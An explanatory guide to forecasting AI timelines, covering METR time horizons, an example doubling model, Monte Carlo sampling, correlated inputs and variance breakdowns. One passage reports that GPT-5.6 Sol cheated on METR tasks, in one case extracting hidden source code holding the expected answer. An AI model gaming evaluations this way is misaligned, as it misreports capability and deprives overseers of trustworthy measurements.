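# How to build and evaluate probability distributions over AI timelines when the right model is unknown

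## What a timeline distribution is and where its uncertainty comes from

An AI timeline is a forecast of when some AI milestone will arrive, such as the first system that can replace a company's programmers or the first that outperforms people at every task. Careful forecasters usually give a timeline distribution rather than a single year. The distribution is the set of probabilities, one for each future date, that the milestone will have arrived by then.

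*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, covers several methods forecasters use to get these probabilities, including surveys of experts, prediction markets, models that project the growth of computing power, and scenario analysis. The resulting estimates differ widely and change quickly. Central estimates from markets and computing-power models place artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) in the 2030s. The latest large survey of experts had a median of 2047 for a related milestone, thirteen years earlier than the median from a survey one year before. Because the middle of a distribution can shift this much, its width matters at least as much. The width is also harder to justify, because nobody knows the right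 model of AI progress.

### Reading the curve

A timeline distribution can be plotted as a curve showing the probability that a milestone has arrived by each date. The curve never falls, because a milestone that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2031. The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates at which it crosses 10% and 90%, so the forecaster sees a one in ten chance that the milestone arrives by the 10th percentile date. There is an 80% probability that it arrives between these two dates, and the further apart they are, the more uncertain the forecaster is.

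The curve need not reach 100%. An invented forecast might reach 40% at the end of 2031 and 50% at the end of 2033, then rise slowly to 80% and stay there. The remaining 20% is the probability that the milestone never arrives, perhaps because it is impossible, or because a catastrophe or a lasting ban ends the work first. This curve has no 90th percentile. Its median is the end of 2033 over all futures, but the end of 2031 over only those in which the milestone arrives, because 40% is half of 80%. A reader who compares two published medians needs to know which kind each one is.

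### The time horizon

Many recent forecasts start from a measurement called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It also runs an AI agent six times on each task, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the agent's chance of success as a function of how long the task takes humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon as the shorter time at which it crosses 80%.

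So the horizon measures how hard a task is in human working time, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon can also have very different success rates on different two-hour tasks, rather than 50% on each. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, whose 50% horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

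The 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks give unreliable values above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Human times on the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the others.

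Measurements since May have been harder to use. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treats runs with cheating, The Decoder reports, and METR considers none of these values reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's newest results, from 20 November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities still grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Performance on work that needs judgement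 lags behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

A horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's own researchers found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates 80% horizons on real work inside AI companies at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, the latter after Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the research tasks that OpenAI rates at two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March. Part of the gap between Naam's estimates and METR's horizons comes from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to each task, and an expert who knows the field might be up to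 ten times faster. Naam's figures imply a gap wider than tenfold, though, so this difference probably does not explain all of it.

Forecasters sometimes fix the date and spread their probability over the horizon instead. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Each number gives one point on a separate timeline curve, with an 80% chance that a horizon of about 15 hours arrives by the end of 2026, a 50% chance for 24 hours and a 20% chance for about 40. By early March, with Opus 4.6 already at 12 hours, Cotra judged her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

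### A small example model

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, a forecaster can turn it into an arrival date with one line of arithmetic. Let H be today's 80% time horizon, R the horizon that the milestone requires, and T the doubling time, meaning the calendar time in which the horizon doubles. After n doublings the horizon is H × 2ⁿ. Setting that equal to R and solving for n gives n = log2(R / H), and each doubling takes T months, so:

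months to the milestone = T × log2(R / H)

We can set H to 3 hours, close to METR's 80% value for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, R to 2,000 hours, about one working year, and T to 4 months. The doubling time T depends on which models are counted. METR finds that the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days across all models since 2019, every 131 days counting only models since 2023, and every 89 days counting only those since 2024. Four months is close to the middle figure, and METR describes the trends for the 50% and 80% horizons as very similar.

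Then R / H is about 667, which takes 9.4 doublings. At 4 months each, they take about 37.5 months, so counting from May 2026, the milestone arrives in June 2029.

That date comes from an example meant to illustrate a method, and it is not a forecast to plan around. R in particular is an assumption, because no experiment has shown that an AI with a one-year horizon could do any particular job. It is also unclear what such a horizon would mean, as one of the main contributors to METR's original paper on time horizons concedes. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, while METR's tasks are self-contained, so we can't tell from the measurements whether "a year" means a year with a manager's regular feedback or a year alone.

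The formula does show which inputs matter most. Halving H or doubling R adds one doubling, which takes four months. A correction that METR (2026) made in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and an error of that size in H moves the arrival date by little more than a month. Naam reads 4 hours off METR's chart for Mythos Preview, where the example uses 3, and this brings the date forward by less than two months. Replacing the 3 hours with his figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI delays the date by fourteen months. T multiplies the number of doublings, so adding one month to T delays the date by 9.4 months.

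### Why the date is uncertain

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values of the numbers inside a given model. For example, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. If H, R and the equation stay fixed, the milestone falls 33 months after May 2026 at the low end of that interval and almost 50 months after at the high end. The interval may be too narrow, since it is based on one set of tasks and one starting year. On METR's earlier, smaller task suite, the estimate for the same period was 165 days.

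Structural uncertainty is not knowing which equations, variables and causal links the model should have. The example model holds T constant, so nothing that happens to AI along the way can change the pace of progress. That assumption may already be false. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. If it is roughly right, T shrinks as H grows, and the example model has no term for that.

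Other mechanisms could slow growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised data, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable fraction of the computing budget. A forecaster cannot account for both speedups and slowdowns just by widening the range for T based on past data, because T still stays fixed within each run and a mechanism that has only begun to act may have had little effect on that data.

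In practice, the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how someone writes the model. The AI Futures Model, from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a parameter for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes. According to the same author at METR, varying that parameter alone can move the model's forecast date for an automated coder, an AI able to replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project, between 2028 and 2050. This is formally parameter uncertainty, but different values produce different shapes of growth, and forecasters have to test each shape separately against the record.

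Even a forecaster with the right equations and parameter values would face uncertainty from chance events. In June 2026 The Decoder reported that the US government was blocking Anthropic's newly released Mythos 5. A decision like that can delay any milestone that depends on a model being in use. More measurements will narrow the range for the doubling time T, and better theory may settle whether T is constant, but neither would have let a forecaster in January predict the decision.

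### From one run to many

A forecaster can use Monte Carlo sampling to get a distribution from the example model. They write down a distribution for each input, draw one value at random from each, and compute the arrival date, then repeat the last two steps thousands of times. If 3,200 of 10,000 runs reach the milestone before 2030, the timeline curve is at 32% at the start of 2030.

An ensemble is a set of runs or models used together. Each run or model is a member, and the spread is how much the members differ. In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, all members share one structure and differ only in their parameter values, as with thousands of runs of the formula above. The members of a multi-model ensemble have different structures. For example, one might keep T constant while another lets AI speed up its own development. Climate scientists have used both kinds for two decades.

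An ensemble can only contain futures that its members can produce. In the example model, any finite doubling time eventually brings the horizon to R, so every run ends in arrival and the curve climbs to 100%. Adding more runs would not change this, because the equation cannot produce a future in which the milestone never comes.

The 32% is therefore a share of model runs, and it depends on the input ranges and equation that someone chose. A colleague with the same evidence but a different equation may get 15% or 60%. Weather forecasters face a milder version of this problem because they can check how often it rained on the hundreds of days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Forecasters of advanced AI have no such record, and Sarma and colleagues cite the lack of resolved forecasts as one reason to call the field's methods immature. This leaves open when a forecaster can treat the spread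 of model runs as a probability.

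## Defining the milestone and choosing candidate models

Two forecasters who publish dates for "AGI" may have different events in mind, in which case their distributions will differ even if they model progress the same way. A forecaster therefore has to define the milestone before choosing a model.

### How far the definition moves the date

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues report that the median for the automation of all occupations was 2116, and they read that question as covering economic deployment as well as capability. If respondents considered only capability, the 69-year gap is odd, because a machine that outperforms people at every task could do all the tasks that make up any job. A forecaster who averaged the two dates as estimates of the same milestone would get about 2081, which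 is not an estimate for either question.

The wording of a question shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the milestone stays the same, according to Sarma and colleagues. For example, researchers answer differently when given a year and asked for the probability than when given a probability and asked for the year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts used a demanding milestone in 2026, an AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date was 2050, assuming such an AI arrives before 2100, and the median probability of that was 80%. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, but Sarma and colleagues note that its criteria set a lower bar than many definitions. Forecasting platforms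 need questions that somebody can settle, which tends to make their targets narrower and easier to reach.

### What a usable definition fixes

A definition of the milestone has to specify which tasks count. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes jobs that are mainly physical. If a definition includes them, the forecast depends on progress in robotics.

The milestone definition also has to specify a success rate. The example model's date of June 2029 is for 80% success. If 50% were enough, the starting horizon would be at least 16 hours instead of 3. At most seven doublings would then remain, and the model would put the milestone no later than September 2028.

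Whether an AI milestone has been reached can depend on cost and deployment. If an AI could do an engineer's work but cost $10,000 an hour, the capability would exist, but few companies would use it. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, its use in products and workflows, and its measurable effect on society. Productivity gains across American manufacturing appeared two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, so the delay for AI may be much shorter, but a forecaster still has to say which of the three events the probability distribution describes.

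Finally, somebody has to decide whether the milestone has arrived. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition captures what people care about, but no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer what it would choose. The example model's milestone could be checked directly against METR's measurements, but these become unreliable far below 2,000 hours.

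Some forecasts are also conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown, for instance. Before that, its forecasters had not settled whether to assume this, and some of them were assuming the opposite of what their supporting documents implied. A distribution with this condition should give earlier dates than one for the actual arrival date.

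### Extrapolating a trend

The simplest models take a measure of AI capability, fit its past growth and find the date at which it reaches the level that the milestone requires. The example model does this with the time horizon, but other measures work too. The AI Futures Project has a version based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the forecaster extrapolates the amount above 1:

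months to the milestone = T × log2((U_R − 1) / (U − 1))

Here U is today's uplift, U_R is the uplift at the milestone, and T is the doubling time of U − 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, has median estimates of 2 for U, 20 for U_R and 5 months for T. Those values give 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive around May 2028. A METR study found a much lower uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks this is an underestimate because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With U at 1.2, the same formula gives 33 months.

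These models need few inputs, some of which a forecaster can check against data. They assume that the trend will continue and that the forecaster knows what level the milestone requires. They leave out whatever causes the trend, such as the supply of chips, electricity and money.

### Reaching a compute threshold

Other forecasters start from the resources that go into AI. Effective compute is the computing power that developers use to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of their software:

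E(t) = C(t) × S(t)

If S doubles, developers can reach the same performance with half the computing power. The milestone arrives when E reaches a required level E_R. If E grows by a constant factor g every year, it reaches E_R in log(E_R / E) / log(g) years.

The main difficulty is estimating E_R. The best-known attempt, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020, took its candidates from the computation in a human lifetime, in evolution and in several processes in between. They range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed timeline models using data from 2022. Growth rates matter less against a range this wide. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so g is 13. At that rate, each factor of ten in E_R delays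 the milestone by about eleven months, and the whole range spans 25 years. It would span far more if growth slowed along the way.

This approach can represent a shortage of chips, because the equation includes C. But it assumes that enough effective compute is all the milestone requires. If AI also needs a new idea, or data that nobody has collected, the threshold is of little use. The simple version also assumes that the rate at which S improves does not depend on how capable AI has become.

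### Letting AI speed up AI research

Growth models drop that last assumption. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an influential example from 2023, has three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that each function takes capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and a general productivity term, and that the outputs determine the inputs of later periods.

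The functions have a form that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For labour L and compute C it can be written:

X = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number a sets the weight of each input, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is 1, extra compute fully makes up for missing labour. When ρ is well below zero, the scarcer input limits output, however much of the other there is.

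Software progress in many of these models follows an equation from the economist Charles Jones. If R is research effort, then:

rate of change of S = R × S^(1 − β)

Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R / S^β. A positive β means ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, a fourfold improvement in software halves the growth rate unless research effort doubles. Human effort alone may not grow fast enough to offset this, but once AI does some of the research, R rises with S. If R is proportional to S^m, the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β). Progress accelerates by itself when m is larger than β and slows when m is smaller, unless more computing power or labour compensates.

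Tasks that AI cannot do limit the acceleration. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90% gives a factor of ten. The last few percent therefore have a large effect on the speed, and they are also the hardest to estimate. A growth model assumes that research splits into tasks that are automated in a known order, and that β will stay near its past value. It can represent both a boom and a bottleneck, but only with many more inputs, several of which nobody has measured well.

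### Using base rates

A forecaster can also ignore almost everything about present-day AI and ask how often ambitious research programmes succeed. In Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which Epoch AI describes, each year of AI research since 1956 can count as a failed trial. If p was the chance of success in the first year, then in the simplest version the chance in the next year, after n failures, is:

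1 / (n + 1/p)

Laplace's rule of succession, a classical formula for such problems, sets p to one half. After 64 failures by the end of 2020, it gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021 and about a 20% chance over the 16 years from 2021 through 2036. But a 50% chance of success in the first year was never plausible. Setting p to 1 in 300, just as an illustration, reduces the 20% to about 4%. Davidson chooses p by comparison with other kinds of project. He also considers measuring trials in researcher time or computing power, so that a year of heavier investment counts as more trials.

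Epoch AI gives the method's overall probability as 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. These results depend on the starting date, what counts as one trial and the choice of comparison cases. The method cannot take account of METR's record of time horizons or any other sign that a trial nearly succeeded. It is useful mainly because it provides a starting point and because its probability curve can stay low for a century, which the example model's curve cannot do.

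### Multiplying conditional steps

The last approach lists everything that must happen and multiplies the probabilities, each one conditional on the steps before it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied it to AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They interpreted the milestone as requiring deployment at scale by 2043, and gave these probabilities:

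| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
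| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, and it is this low in large part because of how the milestone is defined. The first two steps have a joint probability of 24%, and adding the cost limit reduces it to 3.8%. Somebody who wanted to know when such an AI would first exist, at any price, could accept every number in the table and still arrive at 24%, sixty times the headline figure.

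Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always give a low result, and they name two errors that could make it too low. One is to treat a step as necessary when another development could replace it. The other is to use an unconditional probability where a conditional one belongs. For example, if two steps each look 40% likely, multiplying those figures gives 16%, but if success at the first makes the second 90% likely, the joint probability is 36%.

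They argue that they avoided both errors, and some of their estimates do depend on the earlier steps. For example, they assign a higher risk to war and regulation in a world close to AGI, and assume much faster construction of chip factories than they otherwise would. The second error is still hard to rule out. An algorithm efficient enough to run for under $25 an hour would probably need fewer chips too, and the 46% for chip and power production has to account for that. The method makes disagreements easy to locate, because a critic can replace one number and recalculate. But the product is the probability for a single date, so a forecaster who wants a timeline curve has to estimate all the steps again for every other year.

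### Inside the AI Futures Model

Most detailed forecasts mix these approaches. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model uses a trend to set a compute threshold and a growth model to estimate when AI developers will cross it.

The model's inputs are projections of computing power and human labour at the leading AI project. Fixed shares of the computing power go to training, experiments and running AI coders. To estimate the effective compute at which an automated coder becomes possible, the authors convert the trend of time horizon against date into one against effective compute, then extend it to the horizon they think an automated coder needs. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, put that horizon at around 130 years of human work. In the example model, raising the required horizon from one year to 130 would add seven doublings and 28 months. The authors, however, think each doubling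 probably takes less effective compute than the last, since an AI that beats people at tasks of any length would have an unlimited horizon.

The next stage is coding automation. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The authors fit the curve to their estimate of today's uplift and to full automation at the threshold. A CES function with ρ at −2 combines the tasks, so the tasks that AI does badly limit total coding output. Adding coders in parallel has diminishing returns, and a hundred times as much coding labour counts as only about ten times as much. Another CES function, with ρ at about −0.15, combines this labour with the computing power for experiments. These two inputs can replace each other more easily than the coding tasks can.

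The model treats research taste separately, defining it as skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the model, a researcher in the top 0.1% has about 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and AI taste improves with effective compute. AI replaces the researchers whose taste it exceeds, so average taste rises slowly at first and then quickly. Taste matters most after coding is automated, when the model projects progress to an AI that matches the best human researcher and then to superintelligence.

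Research effort is taste multiplied by the output of experiments, and it enters Jones's equation as R. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more coding and improves taste, and the cycle repeats. In 38% of runs with Lifland's parameters, improvements in taste alone are enough to make progress accelerate after full automation. In the median case, though, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved.

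The whole model has 33 parameters, by METR's count. Its authors acknowledge that only some of the values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The model has no separate term for training data, so data can never become a bottleneck of its own, and it leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing.

The August 2026 version addresses the weakest part of the earlier version, the time horizon that an automated coder needs. Forecasters can now also set the compute threshold from coding uplift or the leading AI company's revenue, and each author weights the three methods. The new version also includes the training run that developers need before they can use a software improvement, which makes very fast progress after the automated coder less likely.

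### Checking whether two models really differ

The AI Futures Project found that the three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo described the answers as independent and became somewhat more confident because they agreed. Some extra confidence is reasonable, because revenue and horizons could have pointed to different decades. But the methods are not fully independent. Each one estimates the level of effective compute at which the automated coder arrives, and the same projections of computing power, labour and software progress then convert that level into a date. The same people also chose the parameters for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

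Before counting two models as separate members of an ensemble, a forecaster can start testing for this kind of overlap by writing both in the same notation. In that notation, the simple uplift formula and the example model are the same equation, a doubling time multiplied by a number of doublings. They use different data, so agreement between them is some evidence about the inputs, but it is no evidence that growth will stay exponential, because both models assume it will.

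The next check is to change an input that both models use. If METR revised its estimate of the horizon's doubling time, the example model's date would change, and so would the AI Futures Model's date whenever that model uses horizons to set its threshold. An error in METR's data would therefore affect both dates, and we could not detect it by checking whether they agree.

The forecaster can then change a factor that appears in only one of the models. Slower growth in computing power delays the automated coder in the AI Futures Model but does not change the example model's date, so the two differ in structure. It also helps to compare which futures each model allows, such as a century without the milestone.

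Many pairs of models pass some of these checks and fail others. Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model, described in a METR note, does not use time horizons and never lets AI automate all of the research. But Kwa based it on the AI Futures Model, kept Jones's equation, and took his parameter ranges partly from other timeline models. Kwa's model has a median of 2032, so a forecaster can remove much of the AI Futures Model's detail and still get a date in the early 2030s, but this agreement does not test the assumptions that the two models share.

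## Sampling the parameters of one model

With a single best guess for each input, the example model gives June 2029 but no indication of how wrong that date could be. Monte Carlo sampling can show how much the date varies when the inputs do, and it is easy to compute. Most of the judgement goes into deciding which inputs get a range and choosing those ranges.

### The procedure

1. List every number in the model, including any growth rate that sits in the code and that nobody thinks of as an input.
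2. Choose a probability distribution for each number.
3. Decide which numbers should vary together, and how strongly.
4. Draw one random value for every number, respecting those links.
5. Run the model with these values and record when it reaches the milestone, or that it never does.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 thousands of times. For each date, divide the number of runs that have arrived by the number of all runs.

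Extra runs reduce only the sampling noise. With 10,000 runs, a result of 32% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in most inputs. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws, lets other people reproduce the runs exactly. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the energy use of AI video generation, uses 10,000 samples and the same seed for every result.

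Runs that never arrive have no date to plot, but dropping them in step 6 would make the later percentiles too early. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, keeps them. AI automates the whole economy before 2100 in 89% of those runs. The median year is 2043, and the 90th percentile is given only as 2100 or later. The dates are old, but they show how much the late runs matter. Without the other 11%, the 90th percentile would be about 2070, the year by which 80% of all runs (90% of the 89%) have arrived. Epoch AI lists the biological anchors forecast as giving a 78% probability of arrival by 2100, so its 90th percentile also falls after 2100.

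Averages are less reliable than percentiles here. Davidson's table includes a mean year of about 2051, but a run that does not reach the milestone by 2100 has no date to average, so calculating the mean requires either excluding that run or assigning it an artificial date.

### Choosing the distributions

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. The distribution suits quantities that cannot be negative and that people think about in factors, such as a doubling time that could be half or twice their best guess. It has no upper limit, but very large values are rare.

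A uniform distribution gives every value between two limits the same probability. It makes sense when a forecaster can defend the limits but has no reason to prefer any value between them. A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to ranges whose ends have the same ratio, so the range from 200 to 2,000 gets as much probability as the range from 2,000 to 20,000. A triangular distribution needs a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, which are easy to ask an expert for. Its probability falls in a straight line from the most likely value to zero at each limit. All three distributions rule out anything beyond their limits, so they are risky when an expert's "maximum" means "I'd be surprised by more than this".

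The choice of distribution can move the median as well as the tails. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the required horizon R in the example model lies between 200 and 20,000 hours. A lognormal distribution centred between those bounds on the log scale has a median of 2,000 hours. A uniform distribution has a median of 10,100 hours, with only 9% of draws below 2,000. The higher median adds 2.3 doublings, or more than nine months at a doubling time of four months. A triangular distribution with its peak at 2,000 hours has a median of about 6,650, since most of the triangle lies to the right of the peak.

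Published models show the same effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether better software could keep AI progress accelerating without growth in computing power or human staff. In his model, this requires two ratios to exceed one. The first, efficiency returns, compares growth in the work AI gets from each unit of computing power with growth in research inputs. The second, capability returns, measures whether AI takes over new research tasks fast enough. His best guesses put capability returns at 3.45, but the median of his 200,000 draws is 2.01. Much of the drop occurs because some of his best guesses are not at the centre of the ranges he samples. For example, his best guess for the ease of substituting one research task for another is 0.61, but he samples it uniformly from 0 to 0.83, so half the draws are below 0.42.

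### Running the example model

All three inputs of the example model are positive and uncertain by factors, so we can make them lognormal:

| Input | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time T | 2.5 months | 4 months | 6.4 months |
| Required horizon R | 200 hours | 2,000 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Current 80% horizon H | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours |

The range for T is wider than METR's interval of 107 to 161 days because it also has to cover different choices of starting year. Its upper end matches METR's doubling time for all models since 2019, and its lower end is a little shorter than the 89-day doubling time for models since 2024. The range for R is a guess that runs from five weeks to ten years of work.

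Sampling these inputs independently gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 (about 1.6 years after May 2026), a 50% chance by about May 2029 (about 3.0 years) and a 90% chance by late 2031 (about 5.4 years). The distribution has a longer tail on the late side because the formula multiplies T by the number of doublings, so a slow pace and a distant target together add more delay than the sum of their separate effects.

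In about three of every 10,000 runs, R is below H and the formula gives a negative number of months. AI has already passed the milestone in those runs, so they belong at the start of the curve. Deleting them would bias the result, as deleting runs in which AI never reaches the milestone would, but the bias here would be negligible.

### When inputs depend on each other

Independent sampling assumes that learning the true value of one input would not change your view of the others. This is doubtful for T and R in the example model. If messy real-world work is harder for AI than METR's tasks suggest, progress may be slower and the milestone may need a longer horizon, so T and R would tend to be high together. But a short doubling time could also mean that companies are training their models on tasks like METR's. In that case, the measured horizon overstates what AI can do on other tasks, so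 a low T would go with a high R.

*Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) describes a general tool for this, the copula, which links variables without changing their individual distributions. Ge and Menendez (2015) use one common type, the Gaussian copula, to sample the parameters of traffic models. The forecaster draws a pair of correlated values from a bell curve, converts each value to its percentile, and looks up that percentile in the corresponding parameter's distribution. If the pair comes out at the 80th and 65th percentiles, for instance, T takes its 80th percentile value and R its 65th. Ge and Menendez measure the dependence with Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks, because the conversion changes the values but keeps their order.

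With lognormal inputs we only need to correlate the logarithms of T and R:

| Correlation between log T and log R | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 0 | 1.6 years | 5.4 years |
| +0.5 | 1.4 years | 6.2 years |

The correlation matters little for the median, which stays close to three years in all three cases, but it moves the 90th percentile by a year and a half. A forecaster who reports the 90th percentile therefore can't ignore it. When nobody knows the sign of a correlation, publishing the results for both signs is better than assuming it is zero without saying so.

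Tadepalli samples his six inputs independently because, he says, they come from unrelated data sources. But two of them, the growth of the time horizon and the spread of task lengths, come from METR's task suite. Even inputs from separate sources can be correlated, because they can have a common cause. His two ratios do still vary together. Both have the growth of research inputs in the denominator, so a draw with slow growth raises both.

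### Inputs that stay fixed

A parameter fixed at one value in every run adds nothing to the forecast's spread, however uncertain its true value is. In the example model, fixing the required horizon R at 2,000 hours narrows the 80% interval from 1.6–5.4 years to 1.9–5.1, even though the forecaster has learned nothing more about R.

Modellers fix inputs for reasons such as convenience, a lack of data or a design in which one number seems to define the scenario. The 2025 model behind *AI 2027* fixed an important growth parameter, and *Measured from the feed* samples most of its numerical inputs but not the shares of different video qualities and chip types. Fixing inputs is fine if readers know about it, so a published table of inputs should include the fixed ones and note how far each could plausibly be from the value used.

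### Finding the input that matters most

A variance breakdown estimates how much of the spread comes from each input. In the example model, the log of the arrival time is the log of T plus the log of the number of doublings. If the inputs are independent, the variances of those two terms add up to the variance of the log arrival time.

The 90th percentile of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations above its median. For T, the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(6.4 / 4) / 1.28 = 0.367, so the variance is 0.134. For R, a factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, so the standard deviation is 3.32 / 1.28 = 2.59 doublings. This is 27.6% of the median of 9.38 doublings, and squaring 0.276 gives 0.076. For H, a factor of two is one doubling, and the same steps give 0.007.

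T therefore supplies about 62% of the variance, R 35% and H 3%. These shares are approximate, because treating a percentage change in the number of doublings as a change in its logarithm works less well for large changes. The table shows what would happen if a forecaster learned one input exactly and it turned out to equal its median:

| Input learned | Share of variance | 80% interval afterwards |
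|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.6 to 5.4 years |
| T | 62% | 2.0 to 4.3 years |
| R | 35% | 1.9 to 5.1 years |
| H | 3% | 1.6 to 5.4 years |

The forecaster should start with T, for example by working out whether the trend since 2019 or the trend since 2024 is the better guide. Measuring H more precisely would hardly help. If new evidence narrowed T to METR's interval of 107 to 161 days, R would account for about 81% of the remaining variance. The forecaster should then study what horizon an AI needs to do the job, which may take a different kind of study, such as giving AI systems long projects inside a company.

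The shares also depend on the range chosen for each parameter. H looks unimportant because its range is based on the assumption that METR's tasks are the right ones. Naam's estimate of 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI lies far outside that range. If we widened H's 80% interval to run from 15 minutes to six hours, its share would rise to about 13%.

*Measured from the feed* uses a simpler method, sampling one uncertain input per pass and holding the rest at their medians. The results are easy to read, but they can miss interactions between inputs. In the example model, an extra month of doubling time delays the milestone by 9.4 months if R is 2,000 hours and by 12.7 months if R is 20,000. A forecaster who held R at its median of 2,000 hours would see only the 9.4-month delay.

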